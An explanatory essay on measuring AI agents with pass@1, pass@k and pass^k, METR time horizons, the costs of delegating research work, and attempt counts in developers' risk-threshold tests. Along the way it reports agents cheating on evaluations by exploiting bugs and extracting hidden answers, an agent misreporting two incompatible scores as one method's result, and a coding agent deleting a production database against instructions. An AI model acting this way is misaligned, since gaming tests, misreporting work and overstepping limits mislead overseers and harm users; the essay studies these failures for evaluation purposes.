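| GPT-5 agent, mean of three attempts | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5 agent, best of three attempts | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Method in the original paper | 0.463 | 0.602 |

The agent clearly beat the published method on one score but did worse than even the baseline on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues count the attempt as a win because its two ratios to the published method, 1.27 and 0.87, average 1.07. The other two attempts must have averaged about 0.20 on CPD (A), less than half the baseline's score.

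The rare win and the low success rate are consistent because they support different claims. The win supports the claim that an agent built on GPT-5 can devise a method that beats a prize-winning-level paper on one of that paper's own measures. It doesn't support the claim that such agents do research at the paper's level, because most readers would take that to describe the agents' usual work, for which the relevant figure is one in 15. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends quoting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and never switching between them without saying so.

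The agent won one of its three attempts on time series and none of its twelve attempts elsewhere, so it would be a mistake to expect its overall success rate of one in 15, or about 7%, in every environment.

An agent can also get a high best-of-k score without improving on the baseline it was given. One of the environments concerned continual learning, in which a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The agent's best attempt reached 94% of the published method's score, while the baseline, whose code the agent had from the start, reached about 99%.

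Garikaparthi and colleagues also resumed the best attempt in each environment with another 12 hours and $10, but the results didn't improve. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every agent arrived at some version of the same idea, so further repeats would probably have added little. When the researchers told the agent the main idea of the missing method, it still failed to beat the baselines. This agent seems to have had more trouble carrying out an idea than thinking of one. The study's low success rate shouldn't be read as a limit on GPT-5's several successors.

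### Five of 68 open problems

Mathematics offers a cleaner comparison because a computer can check a formal proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs.

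Five models made one attempt per problem, each with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of the successful attempts |
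|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failures. A reader who learned only that Astra had proved problem 548 for $363 would badly underestimate what such a result costs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that most announcements of AI solutions to open problems give "a numerator without a denominator" because they leave out the failures.

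Epoch AI stresses that the five solutions are not a benchmark score. The two solutions found under the same budget for every model are the fair basis for comparing models. The five are better evidence of Astra's ceiling, and they also show that the gap between typical and best results varies by problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so a single attempt was enough to show that it could solve them. It also solved problems 548 and 571 but failed twice on each, and an evaluator who saw only those two failures would have thought the problem impossible for Astra.

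Even the score of two depends on the evaluators' cost limit. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that their software charged Astra at about half its real price, which let its attempts run past $300. During this run, Astra also disproved problem 1, Erdős's oldest open question, for $405. They didn't count that result, but with a limit of $500 the score would have been three.

Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, Epoch AI ran it on 56 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving one of these problems, it would fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time. Some failures may also be due to the need to write the proof in Lean. An AI system's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, so a model could find a good argument and run out of money while formalising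 it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's page tracking the problems, reports that the number solved by anyone had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At least five of the twelve newly solved problems must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. Other systems or people may have solved those five, so the solutions don't show that Astra could have. But anyone who concluded from Astra's failures in September that AI couldn't solve these problems would have been wrong within two months.

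### Lucky, invalid and accidental successes

A success shows what an AI system is capable of only if it is genuine. The more attempts an evaluator chooses from, the more likely it is that the best one resulted from luck, cheating or a correct guess.

When scores are noisy, luck tends to inflate the best one. Suppose an agent builds 20 image classifiers, each of which would classify 70% of all images correctly, and an evaluator tests each on 500 images. The standard error of each measurement is about two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 classifiers will score 73.8% on average, though it is no better than the others. This is another reason to score the winner again on fresh data, where it would average 70%. Testing it again on the same 500 images would reproduce the lucky result.

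Milletarì and Kundu observe that benchmark reports often feature a single record score without estimating its uncertainty. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the GPT-5 agent's win on time series, however, because its CPD (A) score exceeded the baseline by 0.141, while the standard deviation across the baseline's runs was 0.013. But the agent could call the scoring program while it worked and keep whichever version did best, so part of the gain may come from fitting that particular test. Testing that version on new time series would show how much of the gain remains.

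Cheating can distort a maximum far more than an average. If an agent cheats in 5% of its attempts, the chance that it cheats at least once is 64% in 20 independent attempts and 99.4% in 100. If the agent can't solve the task honestly and the evaluator misses every case of cheating, cheating raises its single-attempt score from zero to 5%, but its pass@20 from zero to 64%.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found an example when they tested Anthropic's Claude Code on matching images with text. One version of the agent's method found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time. Another version did the reverse, scoring 0.1% and 79.26%. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as if a single method had achieved both. The researchers rejected the result after checking it, but an evaluator who looked only at the submitted numbers would have seen excellent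 scores in both directions.

The treatment of cheating can matter enormously even for measures of typical performance. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

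| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

These figures are 50% time horizons, which depend on how often single attempts succeed, not on the best of k attempts. Even so, the highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A best-of-k score from the same attempts would be even less robust, because one undetected case of cheating could decide the result for a whole task.

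Formal proofs mostly avoid both problems. Epoch AI checks them with Comparator, a program built to resist deliberate cheating. It compiles the proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the original statement without extra assumptions, and checks every step from scratch. A proof that passes is equally good whether it came from the first attempt or the hundredth. Most AI research has no such checker, so someone has to read the winning attempt's code and logs. This is less work than it sounds, because a claim about the best a system can do needs only one valid attempt, and the evaluator can start with the best one.

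Guessing becomes a problem when a task has few possible answers. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 94% of the time, and a thousand guesses at a whole number between 0 and 999 will include it 63% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of successes and reporting how many are false. In machine-learning research, a low pass mark also lets an agent succeed by chance. An agent that only has to beat the baseline's average score by any margin could retrain the unchanged baseline with a new random seed and pass about half of the time. Ten such attempts would include at least one pass 99.9% of the time.

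### Does today's best result forecast tomorrow's typical one?

Some people take successes seriously even when they are too rare to be useful. They argue that training makes rare successes common, so a model's best-of-k score today roughly predicts how well its successors will do in a single attempt.

The argument draws on how developers train models by reinforcement learning. A model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. This can work only if some attempts succeed. With eight attempts per round, a model that succeeds one time in five will have at least one success in 83% of rounds, compared with 0.8% for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand.

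Several studies fit this account. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. As with the Qwen model that Milletarì and Kundu studied, the model could probably already solve, on some attempts, most of the problems it learned to solve regularly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions. Trained models clearly led with up to 64 attempts, but the untrained models had nearly caught up by 256.

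If that is right, best-of-k should help in choosing which model to train. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) tests this by using pass@k at large k, measured before reinforcement learning, to predict pass@1 afterwards. The paper reports that pass@k predicted much better than the models' ordinary accuracy at the same stage, which was sometimes higher for models that did worse after training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it.

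Successive models on FrontierMath show the same pattern over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, earlier models had between them solved 13 of the 48 problems in the benchmark's hardest tier before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted it. In one run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 but only four of the other 35. The earlier models' combined result was a good guide to what the next model would solve in one run. This doesn't prove that training turned rare successes into common ones, because some problems are easier than others and any new model would probably solve the easy ones first.

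The opposing view is that pass@k neither predicts performance after training nor limits it. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) describe a case where it did not predict performance. They trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics in several ways and then tested it on 100 much harder problems. Before and after training, the model solved 20% to 23% of the hard problems in a single attempt and roughly three times as many in 16 attempts. If training makes rare successes common, the model had plenty of room to improve. Yet no trained version did significantly better than the original on these problems, and some did worse.

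This evidence is limited because the training included no hard problems, so the model could not learn from its rare successes on them. But even on problems like those in training, the best method raised the single-attempt score by only about five points, to 63%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 97%. A forecast that the single-attempt score would soon approach pass@32 would have been far off for that training run, though longer training might have closed more of the gap.

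There is stronger evidence that a model's best-of-k score does not limit what it can solve after further training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found that, on one category of tasks, reinforcement learning lowered the single-attempt score from 36.3% to 33.5% but raised the share solved within 64 attempts from 77% to about 81%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning started from a model with no prior fine-tuning.

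Results also depend on the stage of training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that pass@1 rose early in training while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply, and that both rose slowly later. The early results alone would suggest that training narrows what a model can do, and the later ones the opposite.

Qu offers a way to reconcile these findings. A model may be unable to produce a complete solution but able to carry out every step separately. In experiments with small models on artificial problems, reinforcement learning failed when the models never produced a complete solution, but led to large gains after they had seen a modest number of examples of how to combine the steps. From the original pass@k of about zero, one could correctly predict that reinforcement learning alone would fail, but not how little extra help the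 models needed.

Best-of-k is therefore a reasonable forecast when a developer can check successes automatically, when they occur often enough for the model to learn from them, and when the training covers similar tasks. Whether or not these conditions hold, it is a poor upper limit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half the problems in the three easier tiers, roughly the level Epoch AI had estimated GPT-5 would never reach.

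Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with short, checkable answers. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran no training experiments on their research environments, because only the leading models make any real progress there. The GPT-5 agent won once in 15 attempts. At that rate, collecting ten wins to train on would take about 150 attempts and up to 1,800 hours on one processor, which a large developer could easily afford. But the agent's one win came in the time-series environment. If that pattern held, all ten wins would come from there, and training would have no wins to reinforce in the other four environments.

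## How reliable must a research agent be before work can be delegated to it?

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to clean a dataset overnight, and the agent makes one attempt. If it deletes a tenth of the records by mistake, the researcher may not notice until a model trained on the data performs badly. Knowing that the agent would get the job right at least once in twenty attempts doesn't help much, because it made only one, and the researcher would have had to redo much of the work to pick a good result out of twenty. The researcher needs to know the chance that this one attempt is right, which the single-attempt score estimates.

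An agent's single-attempt success rate is enough when one failure doesn't affect the other jobs. An agent that summarises thirty papers and gets each summary right 90% of the time produces 27 good summaries on average. But if it prepares thirty batches of training data with the same success rate, and one corrupted batch ruins the model, the chance that all thirty are sound is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is the right measure for such work, though it would be far too strict for the summaries.

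### Ten steps in a row

A single research task often has many steps, and a failure at any one of them can ruin the result. An agent may have to complete ten, including downloading data, cleaning it, writing training code and choosing settings. If every step must succeed, and each does so 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

If the agent can retry each step once and notices every failure, a step goes wrong only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 90% of the time (0.99^10). If it notices no failures, it never retries, and the success rate stays at 35%. More generally, if each try succeeds with probability p and the agent notices a share d of its failures, one retry raises a step's success rate to p + (1 − p) × d × p. Unlimited retries raise it to p / (1 − (1 − p) × d).

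| Share of failures noticed | Whole task succeeds, one retry per step | Whole task succeeds, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% | 58% |
| 90% | 83% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Detecting failures matters much more here than the number of retries. If the agent detects half of its failures, allowing unlimited retries instead of one adds about one percentage point. Raising that share to 90% adds 26 points, even with a single retry.

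It also matters when the agent detects its errors. If it can tell only at the end that something went wrong, it has to repeat all ten steps. Allowing one full repeat raises the chance of success to 58% and the average work to 16.5 steps. If the agent instead checks each step and can repeat a failed one once, the chance of success is 90% and the average work is about 11 steps.

The steps in a real task are not independent, and the simple formula is often too optimistic. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, describes experiments in which early errors made later errors more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. One reasoning model stayed fairly accurate up to its hundredth turn. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure grows during a run, and advises users to plan for lower reliability than a constant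 failure rate would predict.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models told to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones, so asking an agent to review its own work may not make it more reliable. Suppose a review repairs half of the wrong steps in the example, which make up 10% of all steps. That fixes 5% of all steps, so the review does more harm than good if it also spoils more than one in 18 of the correct steps. A failed test or a crashed program is a safer signal because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

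### Failures that look like finished work

The best data on how often a user would notice that an agent had failed come from office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final records with the correct ones and fails the attempt if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary.

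Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 of the models. In 85% of them, the agent ended with a normal closing message. In 67%, it had also changed some records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. A supervisor who judged success only by these signs would have noticed one failure in three. In the ten-step example, the chance of success is 48% if a third of failures are noticed and each step can be retried once.

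These are not research tasks, and the share could be higher or lower in machine learning. A training script that crashes is easy to notice, but one that accidentally trains on the test data finishes normally and reports an excellent score. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions the same problem at OpenAI, where research work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

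The 20 attempts per task also show how differently the measures rank models:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20, as published | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 (20.1%) |
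| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |

Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20), the highest share of all 18 models, but its estimated share solved in all 20 (pass^20) is only 18%. Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives too high a figure on average. For example, a task solved 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a task. They prefer this method because a strict count gives zero to any task with even one failure, and so separates models poorly on hard tasks. By the strict count, Kimi K3 solved 13% of the tasks every time.

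GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single-attempt score, almost level with Kimi K3, but second on pass^20. It solved 231 tasks every time and 147 never, so its results varied on only a quarter of the tasks, compared with four fifths for Kimi K3. A user with a dependable checker and a budget for 20 attempts would do better with Kimi K3. Without a checker, a user who had learned which tasks Astra can do would choose Astra for those and keep the rest for people.

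Establishing that an agent is reliable takes many trials. An agent that has succeeded 20 times in a row at a task could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same 95% standard used for runs of failures. Establishing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 successes in a row.

### Can a user predict the failures?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this division of work between people and agents a central reason for looking beyond average scores. It works only if the agent's failures are predictable, which an average doesn't show. The researchers, at Princeton University, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and defined twelve measures under four headings:

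| Heading | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail |
| Safety | How much harm its failures do |

A study of 14 models on two benchmarks found that reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The project's online dashboard, hosted by Princeton University, covers 24 months and shows the same pattern. Reliability has improved moderately on highly structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. If that difference extends to research, which is mostly open-ended, benchmark accuracy will overstate how much research people can safely delegate.

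The measure of outcome consistency gives a task full marks if every attempt has the same result, even if they all fail, and roughly zero if the results are mixed. MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 business tasks on every attempt, so it would have scored almost perfectly. This may partly explain why smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, so a user has to look at both consistency and accuracy.

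Reliability doesn't have to lag behind accuracy, either. In the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored seven points lower than the older GPT-5.4 on a single attempt, but the number of tasks it solved on every attempt was nearly twice as high. One benchmark can't overturn the Princeton result, but that paper, from February 2026, predates models like Astra, which may combine accuracy and reliability differently.

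The most worrying result for delegation is that recent models have not consistently become better at telling which tasks they will fail. They have become better calibrated, which means their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which results to check. The type of task can be a better guide. In the business tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its attempts in retail and 8% in car insurance.

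### The cost of delegation

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on the price of attempts, checks and mistakes:

expected cost = N × (A + C) + U × L

Delegating a task to an agent saves money if the expected total cost is less than the cost of having a person do it. To get that total, multiply the average number of attempts by the cost of making and checking each one, then add the expected loss from undetected errors. The expected loss is the chance that the user unknowingly ends up with a wrong result, multiplied by the loss such a result causes.

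Suppose again that a task takes a researcher a day and costs $1,200, while each attempt by an agent costs $60. Assume for now that the researcher makes no mistakes and that the agent's attempts are independent. With a check that catches every error, the user reruns the agent until the result is right, which takes 1/p attempts on average, and U is zero. With no check, the user runs the agent once and accepts the result. The last two columns give the largest loss per undetected error at which the agent is still cheaper than the researcher.

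| Success rate per attempt | Total cost with a perfect $75 check | Total cost with a perfect $540 check | Largest affordable loss, no check | Largest affordable loss, $75 check that misses 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $270 | $1,200 | $2,280 | $10,500 |
| 80% | $169 | $750 | $5,700 | $42,450 |
| 99% | $136 | $606 | $114,000 | $1,054,200 |

A 50% success rate is enough when checking is cheap and accurate. An agent that speeds up a training script half the time costs $270 per success, and making it more reliable could save at most $135 of that. But when expert review costs $540 per result, an agent that is right half the time saves nothing, while one that is right 80% of the time saves $450.

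When nobody will check the work, how reliable an agent must be depends on how much damage a mistake would do. An 80% success rate is enough for a rough literature search, where a mistake might waste a day or two of somebody's time. It is far too low for setting up a $100,000 training run, because a 20% chance of ruining the run is an expected loss of $20,000. At 99%, the expected loss falls to $1,000, and delegation is barely worthwhile. For a million-dollar run, the expected loss at 99% is $10,000, which is too much to accept without a check.

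An imperfect check can be worth more than a better agent. If a check misses one error in ten, delegating to an agent that is right half the time is worthwhile as long as each undetected error costs no more than $10,500. Without a check, that limit falls to $5,700, even for an agent that is right 80% of the time.

L is usually the least reliable number in such a calculation because it averages over mistakes of very different sizes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change it. If 99 of every 100 mistakes cost $500 and the other costs $1 million, the average loss is about $10,500, and a user who had seen only the ordinary mistakes would underestimate it by a factor of 21. Aviation therefore sets a separate target for catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight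 hours. Nobody could repeat tasks enough times to show that an agent meets such a target, but a developer can limit the possible damage by denying the agent permission to delete data or start expensive runs.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are the best-known figures on how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the agent six times per task, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those chances of success.

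An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then the highest on record, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% figure was about the same as that of older models, so the release would have made little difference to someone who needed four successes in five, even though it was a breakthrough for someone who needed only occasional successes.

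Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, reached a time horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing a horizon of about four hours at 80%. These figures come from a later and larger set of tasks than those for Opus 4.5, so the two models' figures aren't strictly comparable.

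In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, objects that a chart based on 50% success gives no information about reliable performance, and that no one has data at 95% or 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Extending the existing curves to 99% gives little reliable information. If, as METR's method assumes, the odds of success change steadily with the logarithm of task length, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, and those for Claude Mythos Preview about ten minutes. Both are extrapolations, and a small error in either model's 80% figure would change its estimate greatly.

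METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been alike. That may hold over several years, but a single release can raise the 50% horizon without raising the 80% one, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. A buyer therefore can't safely infer one from the other.

A 50% horizon doesn't show how consistently a model performs on each task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise the tasks it always solves could delegate them with much more confidence than "50%" implies.

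All these numbers are rough. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of two in each direction, and more for models like Claude Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision than for software.

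The direction of the likely bias matters more for delegation. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and the companies don't measure success as METR does, so the gap with METR's results is suggestive at best.

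In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with new evidence on work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. In one test, the models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so choosing the best of several attempts would not have helped.

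### People fail too

One objection is that this standard would disqualify most human researchers. They write bugs, misread results and spend months on ideas that fail, yet laboratories still delegate work to them. METR's measure of task length also makes people look more reliable than they are, because it is generally based on those who completed the task and leaves out those who failed.

The reply is right that the agent should be compared with a fallible person. If the researcher in the cost example would unknowingly deliver a wrong result 5% of the time, an unchecked agent with an 80% success rate is cheaper when a wrong result would lose up to $7,600, rather than $5,700. An agent with a 99% success rate is cheaper whatever the loss.

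But most failures in research are ideas that didn't work, and the researcher knows they didn't. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's interviews with two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. These ideas took effort to try but didn't slow down anyone's training, because an idea had to reduce the training time to be accepted. When METR gave the same problem to AI agents, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. A user who trusted those results would have been worse off than one whose agent reported failure.

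Exploratory research can tolerate a high failure rate, but operating a training run can't. If each of ten ideas has a 10% chance of working, at least one works about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If a training run has ten critical steps and each has a 90% chance of going right, the run succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because somebody has to test each idea, and testing is a chain of steps. A bug can make a good idea look worthless, and people rarely return to an idea that seems to have failed. If each test takes ten steps at 90% reliability, the chance that an idea is good and passes its test falls from 10% to 3.5%, and the chance of finding at least one good idea among ten falls from 65% to 30%. At 95% reliability per step, the chance of finding at least one is 46%. The developer could get about the same gain by testing seven more ideas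 at 90% reliability, which may well be cheaper than building a better agent.

A developer with one large training run can't compensate in that way. It has to get each critical step right or catch any error before the run wastes much computing time. OpenAI's agents are still far from doing this alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involve launching them.

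## How many attempts should a test for a risk threshold allow?

An agent that launches training runs correctly a third of the time can't work unsupervised. It may still be dangerous, because someone who can tolerate many failures needs only the successes. To guard against such dangers, the leading developers publish safety frameworks that set risk thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have one for AI research.

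Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the main worries: a model could subtly sabotage the work of researchers who rely on it, malicious groups could use it to develop dangerous systems, and AI progress could become too fast for human oversight. A test can miss a model that poses these risks or flag a harmless one. The number of attempts evaluators allow affects which mistake they make more often.

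### What the thresholds imply about attempts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to improve AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". It reaches the acceleration level if its use results in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

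Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also describes two ways to cross the threshold. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. It also crosses if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating research, for which Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, set a lower bar, which was whether the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely, and did not mention cost.

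OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the model against a level of AI self-improvement that OpenAI calls High. It uses indicative thresholds, which are test scores that would suggest a model has reached that level.

| Threshold | Limit on cost | Number of attempts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Google, automation | About the cost of the human team | As many as the team's budget would buy |
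| Anthropic, substitution | Up to five times the human cost | About five times as many |
| Google and Anthropic, acceleration | None | None, because the evidence is the observed pace of progress |
| OpenAI, indicative score | None given | Depends on how OpenAI runs the test |

The difference between the two cost limits can be large. Suppose again that a task costs $1,200 when a researcher does it and $60 per attempt when an agent does, and that checking is free. Google's wording would allow 20 attempts and Anthropic's 100. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 33% of the time in 20 attempts and 87% of the time in 100.

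A success among several attempts doesn't automatically count under either wording. "All-inclusive" costs presumably include the failed attempts and the checking. If a person has to pick out the good result, the model hasn't fully automated the work.

An acceleration threshold does not require choosing k, the number of attempts allowed. If research at a company has doubled in speed, that speed already reflects every failed attempt and every mistake in choosing among results. But a developer can measure the acceleration only after it has begun. Before a release, the developer must forecast it from tests, which again require a choice of k.

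The right number of attempts also depends on who would use the model. Google notes that other groups may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the evaluators do, which is a reason for caution in testing. For AI research, though, it thinks no other group will try much harder than Google itself, so it can also use its own research progress as evidence. By the same reasoning, a test of AI research should allow at least as many attempts as the developer would make in its actual research, so sixteen would be too few for a company that routinely runs thousands.

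### What failures and successes prove

Suppose evaluators know that a model is either dangerous or safe. A dangerous model would succeed in 30% of its attempts at a certain task, and a safe one in 1%. The evaluators can work out how far a result should change their minds by comparing how likely each kind of model is to produce it.

A dangerous model fails a single attempt 70% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time, so one failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.4. A dangerous model would fail all ten attempts 2.8% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so ten failures lower those odds by a factor of 32. The last column below is based on the evaluators initially seeing a 10% chance that the model was dangerous.

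| Result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Odds of danger | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, failure | 70% | 99% | 1.4 times lower | 7% |
| 1 attempt, success | 30% | 1% | 30 times higher | 77% |
| 10 attempts, no success | 2.8% | 90% | 32 times lower | 0.3% |
| 10 attempts, at least 1 success | 97% | 9.6% | 10 times higher | 53% |
| 10 attempts, exactly 1 success | 12% | 9.1% | 1.3 times higher | 13% |
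| 10 attempts, exactly 2 successes | 23% | 0.4% | 56 times higher | 86% |
| 10 attempts, exactly 3 successes | 27% | 0.01% | 2,400 times higher | 99.6% |

A large k is therefore good for ruling out danger but less good for establishing it, because more attempts give a safe model more chances to succeed by luck. A success on a single attempt favours the model being dangerous by 30 to 1, while at least one success in ten attempts favours it by only 10 to 1.

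Even that 10 to 1 is an average over very different cases. If exactly one attempt in ten succeeded, the evaluators have learned almost nothing, but if three did, they can be nearly certain. A developer that publishes only "solved" or "not solved" omits this information, although reporting the number of successes takes no extra work.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the lowest success rate that would still be worrying. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, evaluators need 9 attempts if the rate is 30%, 29 if it is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. A 1% success rate could matter a great deal if a developer has cheap attempts and a reliable automatic checker, and ten failures would be only weak evidence against it.

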